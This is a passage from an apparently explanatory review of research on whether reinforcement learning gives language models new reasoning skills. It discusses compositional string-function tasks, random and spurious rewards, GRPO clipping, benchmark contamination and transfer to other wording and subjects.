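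The argument has two limits. Training may reinforce a faulty shortcut if it usually gives the right answer, as treating the rhombus as a square did. Training also has no correct reasoning to reinforce if the model never writes a correct trace, so the theorem explains elicitation better than the origin of a new procedure. In the researchers' own run, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly almost every time, but the judge still found errors in roughly 30% of the traces behind those answers. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that rewarding answers is not enough to make the answer depend on the trace, or to make the trace lead clearly to one answer.

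### Functions that the model has never combined

If a base model already solves most problems in a benchmark within 1,000 attempts, few problems remain that could show whether training taught it anything new. Other researchers have therefore built tasks on which the base model nearly always fails.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another reverses the string, so applying it next gives "saehit".

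The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the functions one at a time. The prompts included the functions' definitions only while the model generated the training examples. The researchers then deleted the definitions, so from that point the model could solve a problem only by recalling what each function name meant. In the second stage, they trained it on nested pairs of functions and rewarded it for the correct final string. The test problems combined functions that had not appeared in the second stage.

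| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Neither more practice on single functions (first row) nor imitating correct solutions to pairs (second row) was enough. The model trained by reinforcement learning on pairs also reached about 15% on chains of four. On chains of five, reinforcement learning on a mixture of single functions and pairs gave the model a lead of 4 points at one attempt and about 25 points at around 1,000. The lead grew with more attempts, which is the reverse of the crossing curves. Guessing can hardly explain this, because there are far too many possible strings.

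The skill did not extend perfectly to longer chains. The model solved 64% of pairs, which corresponds to about 80% accuracy per function. At that rate it should solve 51% of three-function chains, but it solved only 27%. Some functions lengthen the string, so later steps may be harder.

A language model also classified the errors on chains of three. Before the second stage, more than half the responses ignored the nesting, for instance by applying one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on pairs, none did, which is a change in procedure rather than style. Most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function wrongly.

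The procedure may not be new, however. A model pre-trained on a lot of code has seen many nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that each applied one function, which could have taught it to stop after one. Reinforcement learning may have undone that habit. Giving the original model the definitions and asking it to work through nested calls would help separate the two explanations. Abdulsalam and colleagues make the related criticism that a large pre-trained model may already contain patterns of composition for the reward to amplify.

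Yuan and colleagues also tested the string-trained model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from 17% to 35%, although the model had done no reinforcement learning on Countdown. A version that had never learned the basic Countdown operations failed completely. The benefit of training on strings therefore carried over to another task, but only when the model already had the component skills for that task.

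### Puzzles with no success in 128 attempts

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter condition. Its benchmark, DELTA, tests whether training can teach a procedure for a family of problems that the starting model never solves in many attempts. The main example comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no solutions existed online. In the HAS family, the program must accept every tape that contains a given run of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

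Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only perfect programs made no progress, because every attempt scored zero and the method had no differences to learn from. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, with almost no perfect programs. When they switched back to rewarding only perfect programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply. The final model solved all the test puzzles.

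Failing a puzzle 128 times does not prove that a model can never solve it. Even if the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, its average success rate could still be about 1 in 4,300. At 768 attempts per step, the 450 slow steps included about 345,600 attempts, which would produce about 80 successes at that rate. The all-or-nothing reward failed on its own, which suggests that the true rate was lower, and partial credit probably raised it before the slow phase began.

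The model may also have learned to write a familiar kind of program in an unfamiliar language, since programs that scan for a pattern are standard in computer science. The results of preparatory practice fit this reading. Practice on a related pattern-matching family led to near-complete success on HAS, whereas practice on a similarly difficult family about comparing numbers did not. On a harder family, PREPEND, the model never wrote a perfect program, even when training gave partial credit.

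Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project in which Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. ProRL counts a problem as newly solvable if the base model fails even with extensive sampling, and its main examples are puzzles with figures made of letters. Sun and colleagues argue that ProRL's large, mixed training set makes it hard to tell why the model improved. Wen, Liu and colleagues note that the ProRL paper also reports a loss on pass@k.

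### Shortcuts in logic circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues count a strategy as new if it is a valid shortcut that the starting model doesn't produce within a practical number of attempts. Their symbol-rewriting model was small and trained from scratch, so they repeated the test on Qwen3-4B, using logic circuits. They first trained the model to remove one logic gate at a time, and gave the gates meaningless names to make textbook rules harder to use. They then gave it problems too long to finish one gate at a time within the output limit.

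After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts per problem. Before it, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. Every successful solution used at least one valid shortcut that removed several gates at once. The model can't have done this by recalling particular strings, because the variable names changed from problem to problem. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a shortcut that neither stage had demonstrated or required. This shortcut reduces "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X, since the part in brackets is always false. But the model may already have known this rule from pre-training and recognised it once it had worked out what the gates did.

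The researchers could rule out that explanation only in the small model, whose pre-training text they had generated. They varied how often that text showed several shortening steps in a row. When the text had the same number of shortening steps but fewer in a row, reinforcement learning produced far fewer shortcuts. So reinforcement learning built the shortcuts from a habit of chaining steps that the model had to learn in pre-training.

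### Which stage of training supplies the skill

Later experiments give conflicting results on how much of a combined skill a model must have before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned individual steps of modular arithmetic and then practised chains of three to five problems by reinforcement learning. It improved only if supervised fine-tuning had already included chains of two. The paper describes this as in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), Ma and Anand found that a model learned to combine steps from a handful of examples that it could not solve by a shortcut. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but did not extend it to longer combinations.

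*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used string functions like those of Yuan and colleagues, in chains of four. With reinforcement learning alone, accuracy stayed below 3%. Supervised practice on combined functions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

Much of the disagreement may come from differences in how often the model succeeds at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, which their model sometimes got right by chance or through a weak existing skill. With 16 attempts per problem, a success rate of 1% gives a 15% chance of at least one rewarded attempt, while a rate of 0.01% gives a chance of 0.16%. On chains of four or five, the success rate may start too close to zero for the reward to have any effect. Supervised examples helped the model get past this problem on the longer chains, and partial credit helped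 on the Manufactoria puzzles.

The studies agree more closely that practising skills separately does not reliably teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning often scored above 69% on each of two skills but usually failed problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

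*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number for the next. After training on pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69.4% of three-problem chains, compared with 40.3% after training on single problems. Because the model trained on single problems already solved many of the chains, the gain could come from either greater reliability or a new skill.

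In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) represented each Countdown solution as a tree of operations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems with tree shapes absent from training. It learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained weak on trees that branched mainly to the right. Pass@k would not have shown these differences, because it counts all correct answers to a problem equally.

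The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that month. This conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s, so a recited solution can't explain the proofs. Both also came with versions for the proof checker Lean, which rules out a lucky final answer. But a finished proof does not show whether pre-training, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning gave the model the ability to find it.

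## Random rewards and leaked test questions

If a model improves because training rewards its correct answers, the improvement should disappear when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specialises in mathematics, and most of the improvement remained. Other researchers then found that the model had probably seen many of the test questions during pre-training.

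### Five rewards for one model

The researchers ran the same reinforcement learning procedure several times, each time with a different rule for giving a response a reward of 1 or 0. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. These are its gains after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
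| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any response with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

The ranking of the format-only and random rewards depends on when training stops. After 150 steps, the format-only reward had produced a gain of 22.0 points and the random reward a gain of 15.6.

The same rewards affected other models very differently. Two versions of OLMo2-7B, an open model, improved substantially only when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Random, wrong-answer and format-only rewards usually left the Llama models unchanged or made them worse. A team that tested only Qwen2.5-Math could have proposed almost any of the five rewards as a new way to teach reasoning.

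### How clipping can strengthen a habit

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and gives each response an advantage:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training then makes the tokens in a response more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. With random rewards, a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. Most of the rewarded responses may be correct, but then most of the penalised ones are correct too, so the rewards don't favour correct responses.

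Shao and colleagues suggest that the signal comes from a safety limit called clipping. The algorithm divides each token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the response. Once this ratio passes 1.2, rewards can no longer push the probability up, but they can still push it down. Below 0.8, they can push it up but not down. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, so clipping tends to move a probability back from either limit.

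*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this becomes lopsided. A token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it is never pulled back down. It is still pulled back up when it falls below 0.68, so on average it becomes more probable. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the two pulls roughly cancel. Over many updates, the model becomes more likely to produce the outputs it already gave high probability.

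One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code while solving a problem. The model could not run the code, so it wrote the output it expected. Before training, 65% of its responses contained Python, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Random rewards raised the share with Python to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracy figures had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain.

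The researchers could also produce the habit of writing code without training. When they made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2 already wrote code in 98% of its responses, and was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. Writing code therefore helps one model and hurts another, although a reader would see the same style in both.

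Code explains only part of the gain. When responses could earn a reward only if they avoided Python, the format-only reward stopped working, but the wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

### The dispute over clipping

When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, although some runs improved by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that, under random rewards, two algorithms without clipping left the same model's performance flat, while GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options. It drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start, which shows that the bias exists, at least in a simple setting.

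Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got nearly the opposite result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also argue that the bias is too small to matter. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The experiments are a stronger objection than the calculation, because a small bias can add up over many updates. With random rewards, the bias pushes in the same direction each time, while the rest of the update changes direction at random. The total from the bias therefore grows in proportion to the number of updates and the total from the rest grows only with the square root, so a bias one seventeenth as large would catch up after about 17² = 289 updates.

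Chen and colleagues propose instead that stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce. In a group of 16 responses with 12 correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total advantage of 3 (before dividing by the standard deviation). Under the paper's formula, random rewards reduce that total by 3 on average, to zero. The average is zero for any number of correct responses. The argument can explain why stronger models train more steadily, but not why their accuracy rises.

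Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in 2025, but the 2026 version of their paper presents clipping as the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, still treats the question as unsettled.

### Completing questions from their opening words

Wu and colleagues suspected that the models were recalling benchmark questions from their training data. They gave each model the first 60% of each question and counted how often it wrote the rest word for word.

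| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC (school competitions) | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B completed a question about perfect powers and 2²⁴ from its opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Given only the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the questions in MATH-500 but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench.

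Some questions end predictably, so a model can sometimes complete one it has never seen. The newer tests help show how often this happens. Given 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, which is newer than its training data, and Llama completed 3. Predictable endings can't account for the gap of more than 50 points between completion rates on MATH-500 and LiveMathBench. Benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, is by far the best explanation.

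Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps to test whether random rewards work when the test questions haven't leaked. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems, and separately on 700 ten-step ones, and tested it on 300 others of the same length. Only rewards based on the correct answer gave steady improvement, and the model trained with them eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding inaccurate answers made performance collapse.

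This comparison changes more than the freshness of the questions. Competition problems call for a choice of method, while these expressions mostly require long, precise calculation. The scoring also gives partial credit:

r = 1 − ½ min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct one. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer 10% too high still earns a reward of 0.45. Wu and colleagues report the average reward, which can rise if the model's estimates improve, even if it rarely gets an exact answer.

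### A low starting score

The prompt was part of the reason Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at only 49.4% on MATH-500, lower than might be expected of a model that had read the questions. Wu and colleagues found that the model, which had no training in dialogue, did much worse when they wrapped questions in the official chat template. Most of its apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it back to the score it could already reach without the template.

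On their project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that switching to a prompt containing meaningless placeholder text raised performance on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training. This was nearly as much as the 21.4-point gain from training with random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower scores for the models before training than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model's reported score was below the original model's score in those evaluations. But they compared published figures rather than running both models through the same evaluation, and a better evaluation might have raised the trained models' scores too.

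### Which explanations remain

The coin toss contains no information about which answers are correct, so it cannot have taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to tell good solutions from bad ones. Adapting to the prompt, using code more often and recalling leaked answers could all have contributed to the gain. Their effects overlap, so adding the 19.4 points from the nonsense prompt to the 15.0 from the Python sentence would count some questions twice.

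In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs of recall. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong answers, it got better at predicting the correct MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of the problems. Llama got worse at both. The researchers could also raise or lower Qwen's score on leaked tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons.

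But Yan and colleagues classified a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly after. A question the model newly solved by writing code would also count as leaked, so the neurons may do more than retrieve answers. On LiveMathBench, where recall is unlikely, the model improved slightly. It improved on the same questions under correct, wrong and random rewards, which Yan and colleagues attribute to better formatting and elicitation.

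Leaked answers also can't explain the results of Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They generated new problems in school arithmetic and applied random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. A version from the end of the main pre-training stage gained 4.3 points on average. A version saved after 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text gained 26.8 points, starting from 13.5%.

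The eight runs behind that average split into two groups. Four finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between about 8% and 17%, close to where they began. The effect also rose and fell as the model's own training continued. Across twelve saved versions from the later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

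In another experiment, Mao and colleagues kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. In the best of 32 runs, the score on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, no run scored above 23%. The model saw no real problem during this training, so it must have drawn on a method or format it already had. The 68.5% overstates what random rewards typically achieve, though, because choosing the best run by its test score uses information about correct answers, which the rewards did not contain.

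### Using sham rewards as a control

A sham-reward run is like the placebo group in a medical trial. It uses the same training as the main run, except that the reward doesn't depend on correctness. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, subtracting the random-reward gain from the 29.1-point correct-reward gain leaves 7.7 points. That is a better estimate than the full gain of what rewarding correct answers added, but it may still include recall, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model remembered it or worked it out.

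Questions written after the training data were collected can help show whether training did more than help the model recall answers it had already seen. On AIME 2024, training with correct rewards raised scores by 15.3 points, and training with random rewards raised them by 10.2. On the newer AIME 2025, rewards that didn't use the correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards kept a clear advantage. Both tests are small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that rewarding correct answers did more than improve recall.

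A random sham reward shows what the algorithm does without any information, while a format-only one also shows how much of the gain comes from putting answers where the scorer can find them. The answers used for a wrong-answer reward need checking first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker missed an equivalent form. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore rechecks such answers before using them.

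One sham run isn't enough. If only half of such runs improve sharply, as in the experiment by Mao and colleagues, a single run has a 50% chance of showing no sharp improvement. The chance that five runs all show none is about 3%.

The same comparison needs a second model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. A newer Qwen would be a poor substitute for a different family, because Yan and colleagues found similar signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo. Testing a different family at only one stage of its training still gives limited reassurance. Shao and colleagues saw little benefit from random rewards in OLMo2, while Mao and colleagues found large gains in some of its earlier versions.

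### New numbers and new wording

Changing the numbers in an old question is another check on recall. If each of 47 boxes holds 83 bulbs, 29 of them rotten, the answer to the bulb problem becomes 2,538. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this on a larger scale by turning GSM8K questions into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed.

Such a fall does not prove recall, because 47 × 54 is harder to calculate than 5 × 5. Researchers can control for this by choosing numbers of similar difficulty and giving the model the same new questions before and after training. The scores in *GSM-Symbolic* come from models that are long out of date, and later models may have trained on its templates, which have been public since 2024. Its method is still useful with fresh templates.

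Changing only the numbers in test questions can't reveal that a model has memorised a method along with the wording that calls for it. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered common benchmark questions correctly when they changed the numbers, but it stopped writing code when they told the same problems through a different story. Training that makes the model write code more often on MATH-500 might therefore do little for the same problems in unfamiliar words.

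## Whether a trained skill carries over to other wording and other tasks

Rewording a test question can reveal that a model depends on familiar phrasing. Researchers who also choose the training text can run a stricter test by teaching a skill in one style of writing and testing it in another, where the taught phrasing doesn't help. If a model trains only on bare sums such as "8 − 3 = 5" and then does better on the bulb problem told as a story, it can't have improved by copying the way such stories are written.

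### False arithmetic in symbols and in stories

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this design with a false arithmetic rule in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*. They fine-tuned five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on a few thousand expressions that followed the rule, then tested them on word problems. Almost nothing in the pre-training text follows such a rule, so a model that applies it to a word problem can't be recalling a stored answer.

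In one version, the researchers changed the meaning of the digits, writing 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and so on up to 9, which became 1, and leaving 0 alone. The training text contained expressions such as "33 × 4 = 77", which means 22 × 3 = 66 in ordinary digits. In one test problem, a chef divides 35 potatoes equally among 23 dishes. The model has to read these numbers as 24 and 12, divide to get 2, and write the answer as 3. The models got more than 90% of new expressions right and generally more than 80% of the word problems.

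A model could do this without changing its arithmetic, by translating the digits at the start and the end. To rule this out, the researchers also redefined addition as a + b + k and subtraction as a − b − k, with k equal to 3, 5 or 7. If k is 3, a farmer who has 4 cows and buys 6 more ends up with 13, and one who has 10 and sells 6 ends up with 1. Adding 3 to every answer would not work, so the model has to recognise which operation the problem requires. The models applied these rules to most word problems too.

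The prompts told the models to answer without writing out their working. Otherwise a model might have written "4 + 6 =" and so turned the story back into the kind of text it was trained on.

More complicated rules brought out a difference between a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

| Rule taught | 3B, expressions | 3B, word problems | 8B, expressions | 8B, word problems |
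|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b becomes a² + b | 78% | 16% | 93% | 73% |
| a + b becomes a² + ab | 32% | 13% | 90% | 72% |
| a × b becomes ab + 5 | 94% | 65% | 99% | 89% |
| a × b becomes ab² | 55% | 21% | 91% | 80% |

The larger model's accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on word problems than on expressions, and the smaller model's was up to 62 points lower. In the first version of the paper, Chen, Wang and colleagues took the remaining gap as a sign of partial memorisation. They also suggested that reasoning may appear abruptly as models grow, but two model sizes are too few to show this.

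Part of the gap may arise because the order of the numbers matters in three of the four rules, and a story doesn't always make that order clear. Under the last rule, for example, 5 boxes of 8 bulbs could hold 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 bulbs or 8 × 5 × 5 = 200. Both models kept the largest share of their accuracy under ab + 5, the only rule in which order makes no difference.

A gap between a model's scores on text and on pictures needs a baseline, because the model may be worse at reading pictures. In one experiment, researchers taught two models false arithmetic rules as text, then tested them on pictures of sums. LLaVa-NeXT-8B scored 99.8% on text and 57.8% on pictures, a gap of 42 points. But it scored only 72.6% on pictures of sums that followed the ordinary rules, so most of the gap came from difficulty with the pictures. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 91.5% on pictures with false rules and 96.0% on pictures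 with ordinary ones.

In a logic version, the researchers swapped the symbols for "all" and "some", and for "and" and "or". The 8-billion-parameter Llama then scored 68.8% on arguments written in ordinary language with the same swaps. This is weaker evidence because the researchers kept the original answer key, so a model that ignored the swaps could also do well.

### What the two registers share

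These models must use some of the same processing for stories and expressions, because training on one changed the answers to the other. Neither a change in style nor recall can explain that. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore change the procedure a model uses, even when the examples are bare sums with no reasoning traces.

A trained skill doesn't always carry over. In another experiment, the researchers froze some of a model's layers so that training could alter only the rest. When they froze the last 27 layers, accuracy was 80 points higher on expressions than on word problems, so the model must have got at least 80% of the expressions right and at most 20% of the word problems. A model can therefore reach high accuracy on the kind of text it was trained on and change very little on other text.

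Training also altered only a small procedure. The models could already turn a story into a sum, and training changed how they worked out the sum. The researchers wrote each word problem from a template for a single operation, whereas the bulb problem needs a subtraction and then a multiplication. Some of the training examples used words for the operation, as in "42 plus 14", which makes them a little closer to the stories. The study does not show whether training on long reasoning traces changes anything as widely shared as addition.

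### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested models on other subjects as well as other wording. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems, one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's traces with correct answers and the other by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They then tested both versions on twelve benchmarks of three kinds, four of each.

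| Average score | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores it averages come to 51.0.) Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well, while supervised fine-tuning often makes a model forget general abilities.

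They summarise transfer with an index. For each benchmark, they divide the gain by the base model's score, then average these relative gains within each group:

index = 100 × (average relative gain on the other group) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

A positive value means that some of the improvement carried over. But a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate the average. On ACPBench, a multiple-choice test of planning, the base model scored 10.7%, though guessing among four options would give 25%. It was probably failing to state its choice in a form the scorer could read. Both trained versions scored between 65% and 69%. Without this benchmark, the average for other reasoning goes from 36.6 to 37.5 after supervised fine-tuning and to 46.2 after reinforcement learning. With it, the formula gives 86 for supervised fine-tuning and 84 for reinforcement learning, which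 hides the difference. (The paper prints 68.6 and 79.6.)

A change in answer format probably explains much of the apparent forgetting too. HaluEval asks a model to tell factual statements from invented ones, so guessing should score about 50%. After supervised fine-tuning, the score fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. A model that had only lost knowledge would score higher by guessing, so the fine-tuned model had probably stopped giving answers the scorer could parse.

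One of the paper's examples suggests how this happens. When asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the fine-tuned model wrote "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively" at points where the base model was more likely to use other words. The style of mathematical reasoning traces had carried over to a task where it didn't help.

The gains from reinforcement learning are better evidence of a general change. The model trained only on mathematics, yet its score rose by 15 points on graduate-level science questions and by 11 on programming. The gains might still come from finishing answers in a usable form more often, and a sham-reward run on the same benchmarks would help to measure that effect. The study found a similar contrast among released models, but their starting points differed. In its main comparison, all five models released with reinforcement learning had started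 from base models, while seven of the nine with supervised fine-tuning had started from models already trained as assistants, which had more skill at following instructions to lose.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

Huan and colleagues also measured how much each kind of training changed the model. They recorded the model's activations on each task, reduced them to the two directions of greatest variation, and calculated how far training moved the average position. On mathematics, it moved 19.2 units after supervised fine-tuning and 8.5 after reinforcement learning.

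This distance predicts transfer poorly. On the non-reasoning tasks, the two models' distances were nearly equal, at 38.2 and 36.9, although one model's average score had fallen by 25 points and the other's had risen by 8. A third version, which learned from the larger model's answers without long traces, had a distance of 113.7 on those tasks, but its score fell by only 17 points.

The researchers compared how the trained and base models ranked tokens, much as Lin and colleagues had done. The average rank differed by about 1 place after reinforcement learning and by 10.6 after supervised fine-tuning without long traces. On one word problem about imaginary weights, the reinforcement-learning model wrote 15 tokens that differed in rank, including "define" and "add". The model trained on long traces wrote 390 such tokens, including many repetitions of "Wait".

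In these comparisons, reinforcement learning changed the model's writing less than supervised training did, but like the token counts of Lin and colleagues, this is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. The type of training also doesn't fully explain the difference, because the supervised runs used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 50 times as high.

### Solving problems and marking solutions

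In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that have learned to solve mathematics problems can also recognise bad solutions. They used 1,001 solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. They created the flaws by deleting a step, shuffling the steps, removing a necessary fact from the question, or having a language model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models marked the solutions from 0 to 3, and any mark below 3 counted as detecting the flaw. The researchers also had 195 people solve and mark an easier selection of problems.

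| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | at least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Accepting a correct solution | at least 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Rejecting a solution with a wrong answer | at least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Rejecting a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The last row runs from OpenAI's o1 to Claude Fable 5. Sun, Yeo and colleagues stress that people's scores dropped much less than the models' between solving problems and marking solutions. But people also rejected 16.9% of the correct solutions. Their rejection rate for incorrect solutions was 58 percentage points higher than for correct ones. This gap measures how well a marker tells bad solutions from good ones, and it is at least about 74 points for Claude Fable 5 and at most 48 for GPT-5.

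Missing a flaw is not always a clear failure of reasoning. All nine models did poorly on solutions from which the researchers had deleted a step, and people were close to chance. In the bulb problem, such a solution might include only the statement that 5 × 5 = 25 bulbs are sound, and many teachers would give it full marks. The marking instructions listed logical leaps as errors, but none of their six examples showed a missing step.

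The models may also have recognised some bad solutions by their style, but style can't explain most of their success with wrong answers. A language model had written the solutions with wrong answers, so the researchers had it write 240 new ones that imitated the tone, sentence structure and notation of the valid solutions. One keeps the original wording about a customer who owes 18,000 and pays 3,000, but gives the remainder as 12,000 instead of 15,000. Five models still detected between 88.8% and 99.6% of these errors. Style may have helped a little, since Claude Opus 4.7 missed 11.3% of the style-matched errors compared with 2.6% of the earlier ones, though the problems were not all the same.

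The control doesn't cover the flawed solutions with right answers. Models detected most of the circular arguments, which had a pompous academic style with phrases such as "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", but many struggled with the shuffled solutions, which kept their original sentences. Some of the difference could come from style, so the circular arguments need rewriting in plain language too.

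The researchers took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, to test whether the correct answer had misled the models. The models reversed their verdict on 50% to 87% of these solutions. This shows that the answer strongly affects the verdict, but the models may still have missed the original flaw, because the wrong answer was a new reason to reject the solution.

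Sun, Yeo and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers teaches models to produce reasoning without teaching them to evaluate it. They acknowledge that they did not test the effect of training. Testing it would require giving a model the same marking task before and after reinforcement learning.

### How much a failed transfer counts

People's skills are often narrow too. A carpenter who works out rafter lengths every day may fail the same trigonometry in an exam, but the carpenter's work still involves reasoning. Training could likewise improve a model's reasoning about bulbs in boxes without changing anything else.

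Suppose, for illustration, that a gain has a probability of 0.8 of carrying over to a new task if training improved a general procedure, 0.2 if it improved a narrow one, and 0.05 if it changed only the style. If the gain doesn't carry over, the result favours a narrow procedure over a general one by a ratio of 4, but style over a narrow procedure by only about 1.2. If the gain does carry over, the result favours a general procedure over style by a ratio of 16.

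How likely a trained skill is to carry over depends on how much the two tasks have in common. A model that improves on problems about bulbs in boxes but not on ones about eggs in cartons has probably not learned even a narrow procedure for removing the bad items from each container. If it fails to improve on medical questions, it may lack the medical facts. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that practice on strings helped with number puzzles only if the model already knew the basic operations. Before treating a failure as evidence against the training, researchers therefore need to check that the model has the knowledge the new task requires and can give its answer in a form the scorer accepts.

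## Rebuilding reasoning models from their base models

Testing a model on new tasks shows how far a gain extends, but not what training changed inside the network to produce it. One way to find out is to add a few parts to the base model, each with an effect researchers can describe, and try to match the trained model's performance. If the rebuilt model solves about as many problems as the trained one, those effects are a possible description of what training added.

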